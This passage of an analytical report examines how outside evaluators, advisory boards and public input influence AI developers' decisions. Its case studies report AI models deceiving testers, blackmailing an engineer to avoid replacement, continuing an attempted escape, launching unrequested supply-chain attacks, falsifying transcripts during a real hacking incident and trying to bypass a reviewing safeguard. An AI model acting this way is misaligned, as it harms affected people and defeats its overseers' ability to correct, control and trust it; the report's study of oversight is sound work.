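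A similar system for AI could remove much of the pressure on evaluators to please clients, and Kalkar and colleagues discuss a common fund that would separate who pays from who evaluates. Rechecking an AI evaluation would be harder than remeasuring the smoke from a chimney, because evaluators still disagree about how to test whether a model would deceive its developer. Random assignment would also leave fewer qualified candidates for each job, since the field has only a few dozen organisations.

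Kalkar and colleagues also see a danger of capture in embedded evaluation, because assessors who work inside companies on the companies' terms may adopt developers' priorities. They want IVOs to examine AI in everyday uses such as hiring, not only catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Some of the researchers work for Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that could benefit from a wider market, but the Gujarat result supports their concern about who pays.

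Licensing would also require limits on what a favourable finding covers. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the IVO examined, and that a changed model should need a new review. Otherwise a company could use an old certificate for a much more capable successor. Frequent reviews would cost more and could delay releases, so developers will probably press for certificates that last longer.

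## Decisions in which outside safety findings were on record

The public doesn't know what prompted the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested. For a few other decisions, both the warning and the developer's account of what it did next are public.

These cases help show what companies weighed against a warning, but they can't be used to estimate how often developers heed warnings, because they became known for unusual reasons: a product failed in public, an accident harmed another company, or a developer chose to publish an unwelcome finding. The record would not include a case in which a tester persuaded a company to wait two weeks and neither mentioned it, or one in which the company overruled the tester and nothing went wrong. Most explanations of the decisions also come from the companies, which have reasons to present a fix as their own idea and a launch as justified.

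### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI overrode a warning from its own employees. The case is relevant to outside testing because OpenAI described unusually frankly how it had weighed people's impressions against numbers that favoured a launch. It would have had to weigh a similar impression from an outside tester against the same numbers.

The April update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this probably happened. In one stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users'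 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had looked good separately but had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of people using the old one. Those given the new version seemed to like it.

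The only negative feedback came from experienced employees who talk to each new model before launch. Some of them told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not call it sycophantic, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published rules for its models discourage it.

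OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back its GPT‑4o update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It chose to launch and finished the roll-out on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see from early use that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

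The testers had access to the model before launch, and OpenAI heard their concern in time but gave more weight to the A/B test. Willison (2025), commenting on the post-mortem, considered this the biggest mistake. OpenAI agreed that it had made the wrong call, though that was easier to see afterwards. Experienced testers may well feel uneasy about many updates that turn out fine. OpenAI didn't publish how often that happens, so nobody can say how seriously it should have taken a vague complaint.

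The users in the A/B test were also outsiders, and their reactions did influence the decision. OpenAI treated their preference for the update as evidence that it was good for them. People can enjoy flattery that harms them, so even a much larger A/B test might have produced the same misleading result.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could sometimes give feedback before a release.

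The testers' warning did not change the launch, but it seems to have helped change the rules for later ones. OpenAI would probably have tightened its process after such a public failure even without the warning, but it would have had much less reason to adopt the specific rule about qualitative signals. OpenAI did not say how many uneasy testers it would take to stop a launch, so it could follow the new rule and still make the same decision again.

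### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

A month later, Anthropic published a much more explicit warning from an outside evaluator. It had hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo gave the model goals and put it in situations where deceiving people would help achieve them.

The snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept it up when Apollo asked follow-up questions. In some runs it tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But Apollo considered the rate of deception so high that it advised "against deploying this model either internally or externally". Anthropic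 published the advice in the model's system card, and Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) then reported it on 23 May.

Anthropic accepted much of the finding, writing that its own staff had seen largely the same behaviour in the snapshot and calling the increase since Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, "highly concerning". But it attributed most of the behaviour to the snapshot being far too willing to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before users talk to it. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts with an instruction to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used an ordinary prompt for a helpful and honest assistant. Anthropic also thought that artificial details, such as a firm called "SocialMedia Co.", made it hard to judge the real level of risk.

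Anthropic worked on the obedience problem after Apollo's tests and released a later version of the model. It had no results from Apollo's tests on that version and relied instead on similar scenarios run with its own automated audit tool. It concluded that the final model would behave roughly like other models already in use.

That conclusion may have been right, but Anthropic could have checked it better by running Apollo's tests on the model both before and after reducing its excessive obedience. If that obedience had caused most of the deception, the model should have deceived much less often afterward. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it "a strange choice" not to hire Apollo again for the final model, but praised the system card overall and thought companies that admitted no such risks were far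 worse.

*Notes on Claude 4 System Card* gives another reason for a second assessment. Auditors who find many obvious problems have little time left for subtle ones, and they may blame a subtle problem on an obvious cause. Apollo's first assessment might therefore have missed many problems that a second one could find. The writer still thought it quite unlikely that the released model posed a catastrophic risk, especially with the stricter safeguards Anthropic had added as a precaution.

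Anthropic did not release the snapshot that Apollo had warned about. Apollo's advice also covered use inside the company, and it is less clear whether Anthropic followed that part. Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed internal and external pilot use of the model, but did not say whether that use included the snapshot Apollo tested.

The advice probably didn't change much. Anthropic says its staff had already seen the same behaviour, and if so, they would probably have tried to fix it without hearing from Apollo. The rest of the system card makes this claim plausible, because it includes alarming results from Anthropic's own tests. In one scenario, Anthropic led the model to believe that an engineer who was having an affair would soon replace it with another model. The model tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs, even when the replacement supposedly shared its values. Anthropic had designed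 the scenario to leave no other way of avoiding replacement.

The card also shows why early findings are more useful. Anthropic found that if Claude Opus 4 believed it had already begun to escape from the company's servers, it would generally continue. Staff added training against this only very late, and the behaviour was still largely present in the released model. Anthropic decided that its security was strong enough to make this acceptable. When an outside evaluator reports a problem at a similar stage, the developer has little time to train it away and may instead add a safeguard or explain why the risk is tolerable.

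### The Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 Hugging Face incident after it happened, so they could not have prevented it. They could still have influenced what OpenAI learned from it and what the company did before training or releasing its next models.

OpenAI let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt work at its offices. They had planned to stay for two days but worked there for six, as they describe in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

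| Time at OpenAI | Main evidence | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected | A first private report, with questions about how OpenAI had put the data together |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more explanation and further experiments | A second report, with a warning that most of the relevant activity might be missing |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search, some of them already in the first set | The final report, published on 26 August after two more rounds of redactions |

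The warning about missing activity came from comparing the transcripts with a copy of the messages that OpenAI's agents had left for one another. If the transcripts were complete, they should have included the author of every message. The investigators drew 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack, and could find the author of only 3 of those 15. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found 6. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

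OpenAI then invited the investigators back to examine a fuller set it had collected. This time they located the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and found a likely author for another 6. The new material also showed that agents had falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts.

Outsiders clearly changed the developer's evidence in this case. OpenAI might have gathered the other transcripts anyway, since its own investigation was still under way, but the outside investigators measured the gap and proposed what data would close it. OpenAI deserves credit for repeating their check and acting on it. If the outside investigators had stopped after the planned two days, they would have based their conclusions on less than a third of the activity.

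Even six days was short for this much material, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They also used it to run twelve searches for particular behaviours, but did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis from three of the searches. OpenAI covered the computing, which the investigators valued at about $400,000.

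They also could not question the model behind about 95% of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told them that its own researchers could not use it. They spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers, whom they described as forthcoming.

OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The formal window opened on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Within that window, the investigators could answer seven questions about what the agents had done and why. They could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. Greenblatt (2026), who summarised the findings for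 Redwood, noted that related behaviour in training since May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems were also out of scope.

The scope was narrow partly because three people could not have examined everything in a few days. But most of the excluded questions concerned OpenAI's conduct, and the answers would have been the most useful guide to what the company should change. METR later asked to analyse internal incidents as an embedded evaluator, but its November agreement excluded that too.

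OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' first private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI limited the investigators to 30 quotations to protect its intellectual property, and they paraphrased other passages.

The investigators' worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in also influenced how they drafted the report. After hearing from OpenAI, they corrected errors and edited "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". They stood by their conclusions, but readers often judge how serious an incident was by a report's emphasis and tone, and readers can't tell which passages, if any, the investigators softened. Publishing two versions, as METR did with its reviews of Anthropic, would have shown this.

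Connecting the investigation to a later decision is much harder. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the outside assessment "informed its own analysis". It credits other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, with helping to identify changes to OpenAI's technology, policies and procedures. This division makes sense because OpenAI had told METR and Redwood not to assess its repairs. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not correct its account of what had gone wrong.

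Two days after both reports came out, OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had paused, and linked the restart to new safety and security requirements. It had been receiving the investigators' drafts for several weeks, so their findings could have influenced the requirements, but the timing alone is weak evidence that they did. *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on the technology blog noze, says that one of the evaluations of OpenAI's next model resulted from the incident. If that is right, OpenAI might have created the test because of what outsiders found or because of what its own staff already knew.

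OpenAI's clearest public use of the report was in its reply to California's lawsuit in November. In a separate pilot that summer, METR and Redwood reported weaknesses that OpenAI says it fixed, though the evaluators had not verified this.

### Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, eight days after the Hugging Face reports. Several outside groups tested the model, and SecureBio had only four business days for its tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests of hacking ability that the company ran with OpenAI. On the main set of 226 challenges, which use real computer systems, Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

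OpenAI had already classed Astra as "Critical" for hacking, the level above High in its safety policy. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company slowed the release because of this classification. OpenAI also restricted the version it rolled out. Astra refuses to write working demonstrations of software attacks, automatic systems can pause or stop suspicious work, and business customers cannot use the model until an administrator turns on access.

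Irregular's result supports these restrictions, but OpenAI probably did not need it to adopt them, because the company's own policy called for strong safeguards at the Critical level. Irregular might have influenced the classification, since it worked with OpenAI on the tests. Judging that would require knowing when OpenAI received the result and what OpenAI's own tests had found by then.

On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published an evaluation which found that Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will later install. Nobody had told the model to do this. According to a later Next Web article, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), UK AISI had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's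 hacking classifiers switched off. The model completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

UK AISI had good reason to look for this behaviour. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack in one of the institute's earlier cyber tests, and the agents' actions had affected real people and organisations. Outside evaluators who work with several developers' models can use what they find in one company's model to decide what to look for in another's.

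UK AISI's report came out 25 days after the roll-out began, too late for outsiders to cite it in arguing for a delay. OpenAI may well have had the results earlier, because UK AISI tested a pre-release version. The date of a public report is poor evidence of when the developer learned of a finding, since a tester may have to wait for permission to publish.

Customers who read only OpenAI's launch material would have seen a more reassuring account. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, OpenAI's monitors raised about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour with Astra as with Sol. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* adds that in this simulation Astra never tried to get round a safeguard that reviews its actions, while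 Sol had tried in 5% of cases.

Both sets of results could be accurate, because OpenAI simulated ordinary programming work while UK AISI tested hacking with some of the usual protections removed. A model could behave better in most of its work and worse in the rare situations where it could attack. OpenAI also acknowledged that a model's awareness of being tested limits what its alignment results can show. A buyer would need both findings to judge the risk, but only OpenAI's was widely available on launch day.

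OpenAI described several general steps it had taken to make Astra safer. It reran old jailbreaks, used its own automated attackers to look for new ones, and deployed monitoring for misaligned behaviour broadly. Monitoring seems the most relevant response to an unrequested attack, but OpenAI presented it as part of its overall approach, so it can't be counted as a change made because of UK AISI.

The 28 September report could still have affected decisions after the launch. OpenAI planned to give vetted security teams a version of Astra that refuses fewer legitimate requests, and to expand that programme over the following weeks. Late findings can change a staged release like this if the developer is willing to slow down or reverse a stage.

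### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day UK AISI published its report, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The new model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI gave up a launch that was only weeks away. The fourth condition for meaningful input requires this kind of change, but Reuters attributed the decision to OpenAI's own tests. UK AISI had found a similar weakness in the previous model, which may have led OpenAI to look harder for it in GPT-6.1. The recent Hugging Face incident would also have given OpenAI ample reason to look without outside advice.

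Developers have some legitimate reasons to act more readily on internal findings than on external ones. Employees can test versions that outsiders never see, report problems earlier, repeat a surprising result the next day and compare it with the model's training data. A developer that receives a worrying result from an outsider with four days' access may reasonably want to repeat the test before it cancels a launch. It can do that only if it leaves enough time between the report and the launch date.

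OpenAI's 2025 rule on behaviour problems may also have made a difference. Still, the employees who tested GPT-4o only sensed that something was off, while the GPT-6.1 tests found that the model exceeded its authority. OpenAI has not yet had to show publicly that it would give up a planned launch because experienced testers felt uneasy, even though the numbers looked good.

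## Advisory boards and expert councils

Members of a standing advisory board serve for months or years, so they get to know the company. They can also give their judgement on questions that no test settles, such as whether a product should exist. A hired tester's job ends with the tests, so a tester who feels uneasy about a product usually can't bring it up again at the next meeting, as an employee can.

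Advisory boards usually have less evidence than external testers, since they meet occasionally and see what the company shows them. Most can't halt a release, though OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can. But companies appoint well-known advisers partly for the credibility they bring, and lose that credibility when a member resigns and publicly explains why. A tester who quits is easier to replace and may have signed an agreement not to give reasons.

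### Google's council of 2019

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. It had picked eight outsiders, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state, to consider problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. They were to meet four times that year.

The council never met. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google told the news site Vox that it was ending the council.

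Google's council failed because of its appointments. It gave no advice before it ended, so the case doesn't show how Google would have responded to any. The pressure to end it came mostly from employees, who probably had more leverage than the advisers would have had, because Google needs its staff every day.

### Axon's board and the armed drone

Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board that worked for several years. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being. Axon gave up a possible product, though perhaps not a very valuable one, since the board had also argued that the technology was too unreliable to use.

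Axon later consulted the board for about a year on a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers. Police would have used the drones only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the trial. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls the trial would need.

On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a very different plan, to put Taser drones linked to surveillance cameras inside schools. Board members had pleaded with the company to hold back, and the board objected publicly the same day. Smith announced on 5 June that Axon was pausing the project. On 6 June, nine of the twelve board members announced they were resigning.

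The order of events makes it hard to credit the resignations with stopping the drone. Smith may have known that members were about to leave, but he had also faced three days of criticism from many other people. The members' public dissent before they resigned may have influenced him as much as their departure.

Smith called it unfortunate that members had withdrawn before he could address their technical questions. The complaint was weak because he had just overridden a year of their work, but he was right that resigning has drawbacks. Axon set up a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council and stayed in the drone business. In 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, which makes small drones for use inside buildings, though the purchase doesn't show that Axon had revived the armed drone.

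Axon also returned to face recognition. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could match faces against a watch list. Axon described this as early field research, not a product launch. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had resigned from Axon's advisory board, told the Associated Press that police should not use technology with such risks without a clear indication of its benefits. Members who resign give up their say in the company's later decisions.

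### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove content from Facebook, Instagram and Threads or leave it up. The Board has the most detailed public record of how a technology company treats standing advisers, though it doesn't advise on how to train AI models. Meta picked the first co-chairs, who then helped it choose the other members.

Meta must follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), for example, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a fake video containing hate speech against refugees. But the Board rules on very few posts. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), it received 558,235 appeals that year and issued 65 decisions.

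On policy the Board can only make recommendations, and Meta has to answer them publicly within 60 days. By 18 August 2025 the Board had made 317, which its own staff sorted as follows:

| Status according to the Board | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out | 60 |
| Published information shows that Meta carried out part of it | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
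| Meta says it has done this or already did, without published proof | 47 |
| Meta declined after studying feasibility | 12 |
| Meta declined | 34 |
| Meta omitted or reframed it | 26 |

The Board's headline figure is that 74% of its recommendations are "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". The rows don't quite match this, because they add up to 315 and the first four make up 77% of that. A bigger problem is that the figure combines finished work with work that is still in progress or that Meta says it already does. Published evidence shows that Meta fully carried out 60 of the 317 recommendations (19%), or 34% including those it partly carried out.

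Four months later the Oversight Board described its record more favourably, writing in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, that Meta had "implemented 75%" of the Board's recommendations. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* then repeated roughly the same figure for what Meta had implemented.

Meta's own count is even looser because it counts a promise to look into an idea the same as a finished change. Meta wrote in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025.

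The Board's count is better because its data team requires proof. But Meta supplies much of the information, and both organisations look better if the number is high. Meta also measures the effects of its changes mainly with internal data, as it explains in *Tracking the Oversight Board's Impact* (2025).

The Board has written a test of completion into many of its recommendations to try to prevent disputes over whether Meta has carried them out. After Meta replaced CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread, with its Content Library, the Board asked it to give former CrowdTangle users access to the library within three weeks of applying. The Board would consider this done once Meta shared a list of those users and showed that at least 75% of them had received access on time. In the appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, Meta declined to share the list, citing privacy, described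 a new application portal, and marked the recommendation "Complete". Privacy may be a good reason to withhold names, but Meta could have published the waiting times without them.

Meta also marked as complete a recommendation that was meant to be measured by a survey of whether researchers could still do their work with the new library. As evidence, it cited its regular contact with users and a log of changes to the tool. Meta labelled both commitments "Implementing in Part", so it was not claiming to have done everything the Board asked, but anyone who counts only the "Complete" labels will miss this.

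Some of the Oversight Board's advice did change Meta's rules. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", to people it had designated as dangerous, which led to more removals than any other single word. The Board argued that the word isn't always praise. After Meta adopted most of its recommendations, the Board's data team found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word rose by 19.5%. The team compared two periods without a control group, so news events could explain part of the rise. In *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) also credits the Board with making Meta's notices more specific for users whose posts it removes after a government reports them.

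### The dispute over fact-checking

The Board had much less success with a decision that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had announced himself. In January 2025 he ended Meta's use of professional fact-checkers in the United States and replaced them with Community Notes, which users write and Meta publishes when people who usually disagree find them helpful. In April the Board said Meta had acted "hastily", according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025). The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that the Board made 17 recommendations about the wider policy overhaul.

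The Board also asked Meta to keep comparing the notes with fact-checking for speed, accuracy and volume, and to publish the results. At the end of 2025 Meta was still "assessing feasibility", a response that Meta's definition includes in the 80%.

Meta asked the Oversight Board for its opinion before expanding Community Notes abroad. The Board warned that this could harm human rights in politically polarised countries and during tense elections. On 9 September 2026, Meta announced tests of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*. The Board publicly objected the next day (Oversight Board, 2026).

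OhMyGeek!'s *Las «Notas de la Comunidad» llegan a Latinoamérica en Instagram y Facebook* (2026) reports that the International Fact-Checking Network thought some of the chosen countries, naming Nicaragua, El Salvador, Ecuador and Venezuela, had the conditions the Board had warned about. Meta was cautious in some respects, keeping the notes hidden from users during the first stage, leaving the fact-checkers in place for now and promising to judge results country by country. The Board could still affect the full launch, but Meta has already said what it hopes the tests will lead to.

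A company can report that it has implemented a recommendation without showing that its practice has changed, as Meta's work on elections illustrates. In 2023 the Oversight Board recommended a framework for judging Meta's work to protect elections, and in June 2025 Meta confirmed that it had one. The Board welcomed this but had not yet seen the framework in use. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement on Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account and of elections in Brazil and elsewhere. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) describes the statement as a call for more transparent and consistent enforcement.

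Members of this Board can make a disagreement public without resigning. They also have some financial protection, because Meta pays through a trust and can't take back money it has committed. The Board still needs Meta to renew the funding, which Meta did in May 2026 for the period to 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). Critics want more than independence. Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights told AFP that effective oversight would need "the power to actually make systemic changes". Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* concluded that few people were satisfied with the result after five years.

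### OpenAI's council and adult mode

OpenAI set up a much weaker body in October 2025. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says that members, who include specialists in psychology, psychiatry and children's use of technology, will advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. They meet regularly with the teams they advise. OpenAI did not promise to publish their advice or respond to it, and wrote that "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

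OpenAI's own examples of influence are modest. The company asked individual members which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and their feedback shaped the tone of the messages. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) also credits the council and a network of physicians with help on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact.

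The harder case was "adult mode", a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica for adults. The public knows about the council's advice from a Wall Street Journal report, not from anything OpenAI has published. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026 and the members unanimously objected. They argued that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One unnamed member, referring to people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach".

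OpenAI kept working on adult mode, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which relies on the same Journal report and so doesn't independently confirm it. At one point, OpenAI's age check misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, an error rate that could have let in millions of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly underage users. By March 2026 OpenAI had postponed the launch indefinitely, but The Decoder reports that it still intended to release the feature.

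The delay is consistent with the council's advice, but the faulty age check was reason enough for OpenAI to delay. The council had predicted that minors would gain access, and its warning may have made staff take the error rate more seriously. OpenAI's decision once the age check works would be better evidence of the council's influence. If it then launches adult mode, it will have acted on the objection about minors but overruled the one about dependence, which also applies to adults.

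Engadget reported that the council had eight members, but OpenAI's page listed six by June 2026 and didn't explain the difference. If any members left in protest, the removal of their names from a web page put very little pressure on the company.

### A duty to reply or eminent members

| | Who chose the members | What they could see | Duty to reply | What happened in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
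| **Google's council** | Google | Nothing, as it never met | None announced | Google closed it after employees protested |
| **Axon's board** | Axon | Some product plans before launch | None enforceable | Axon overrode a vote, then paused the drone; nine members resigned |
| **Meta's Board** | At first, the company and the co-chairs | Meta's answers to its questions, and some data | Within 60 days, in public | Meta must obey on single posts but often declines or delays on policy |
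| **OpenAI's council** | OpenAI | Briefings and meetings with staff | None announced | OpenAI kept working on adult mode, then postponed it |

A duty to reply in public may matter more than how eminent the members are. Google's advisers were distinguished but achieved nothing. OpenAI's advisers reportedly agreed unanimously, but the public has no written answer to their advice. Meta has to reply publicly, so anyone can read and judge its reasons for refusing to hand over the CrowdTangle list.

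The duty to reply makes a refusal visible but doesn't penalize it. Meta can meet its duty to the Oversight Board by writing that it is assessing a recommendation's feasibility, and can keep writing that while it acts against the recommendation. Axon had no enforceable duty to reply to its ethics board and still dropped face recognition for several years.

Four bodies are too few to isolate the effect of a duty to reply. Meta's Oversight Board also has its own data staff, protected funding and binding power over individual posts, and any of these might explain why it has more demonstrable results than the others.

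Comparing decisions within one company removes some of these differences. Axon accepted its board's advice on face recognition in 2019 but overrode the board's vote on drones in 2022. Meta relaxed its rule on "shaheed" but kept moving away from fact-checkers. OpenAI changed the tone of its messages to parents but continued with adult mode. The advisers' standing and the company's duty to reply stayed much the same in each pair, so neither explains why the outcomes differed.

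In all three companies, the advice that met resistance concerned a plan the chief executive had personally announced. Altman announced adult mode on X without telling his own staff, according to The Decoder. Dropping such a plan brings some embarrassment on top of any lost revenue. If that is why these companies resisted, a written reply would help most before the announcement, while the chief executive can still change course quietly. Three cases that became public because of a dispute are weak evidence for this. Regulators' expert committees, many of which advise under similar rules, allow a fairer comparison.

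## Public input into the rules that AI models follow

In August 2025, a few months before its wellbeing council objected to adult mode, OpenAI published a survey in which many members of the public supported erotica for consenting adults. Participants had only compared possible answers to individual prompts and had not weighed the risks that the council later raised.

A developer can change how public opinion affects a model's behavior at every step, often for good reasons and sometimes without meaning to. The developer picks the topic, recruits the participants, words what they see, combines their answers and decides which results to adopt. It then has to train the model to follow the new rule, which may only partly work.

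### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic developed a training method called Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles, the *constitution*. A model produces two answers to a prompt, and an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the chosen one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can understand and debate a list like this much more easily than the opaque choices of paid raters.

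In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that looks for ways to give the public a say in technology, asked Americans to help write a constitution for an AI model and then trained a model on it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps in enough detail to show where the researchers made choices.

The organizers chose the topic before anyone voted. The web page invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!", so participants could say how the chatbot should behave but not whether Anthropic should build it.

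Huang and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and geography. They could not match the sample by race because they relied on the recruiting company's demographic data. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because trial runs without this filter had produced a lot of spam. The filter left out people who had paid little attention to AI, though a widely used chatbot will affect many of them too. The researchers expected this to cause little bias because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but their filter required much more than having heard of it.

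Participants used Polis, a platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, 7 of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and suggestions they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. For example, they rejected a suggestion that the AI should report illegal activity, because a new constitution would not give the model a way to do so. That made sense for this experiment, but the same test would exclude any request that Anthropic could meet only by changing the product or the company, however many people supported it.

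### Agreement across opinion groups

The researchers wanted principles that people with different outlooks could accept, so they did not simply take the most popular ones. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, it estimated the share of each group that agreed, then multiplied the shares together. The result is the statement's *group-aware consensus* (GAC):

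$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Here $s$ is the statement and $g$ is a group. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement. The groups had 708 and 386 members (together slightly more than the 1,002 reported participants), so about 79% of people would agree overall. But the statement's GAC would be 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475, below the cut-off of 0.723, so it would fail. A statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each to pass.

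The researchers, rather than the public, decided how many public statements to include. Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they added the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. They thought training was more likely to work with a constitution of similar length, and the matching length made the two easier to compare. If Anthropic's constitution had been shorter, they would have included fewer of the public's ideas.

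*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The GAC stops the larger voting group from outvoting the smaller one, but it does little for a minority spread across both. If 10% of each group opposed a rule because it would harm them and everyone else supported it, the GAC would be 0.81 and the rule would pass comfortably.

The score also favours uncontroversial statements. Huang and colleagues were encouraged by the high level of agreement and suggested that public participation could transcend partisan divides. But people who agree that a chatbot should be honest and respectful would probably disagree more about what it should do when an honest answer would hurt someone. The public constitution doesn't settle such conflicts between principles, because the researchers weighted every principle equally and left the trade-offs to the model.

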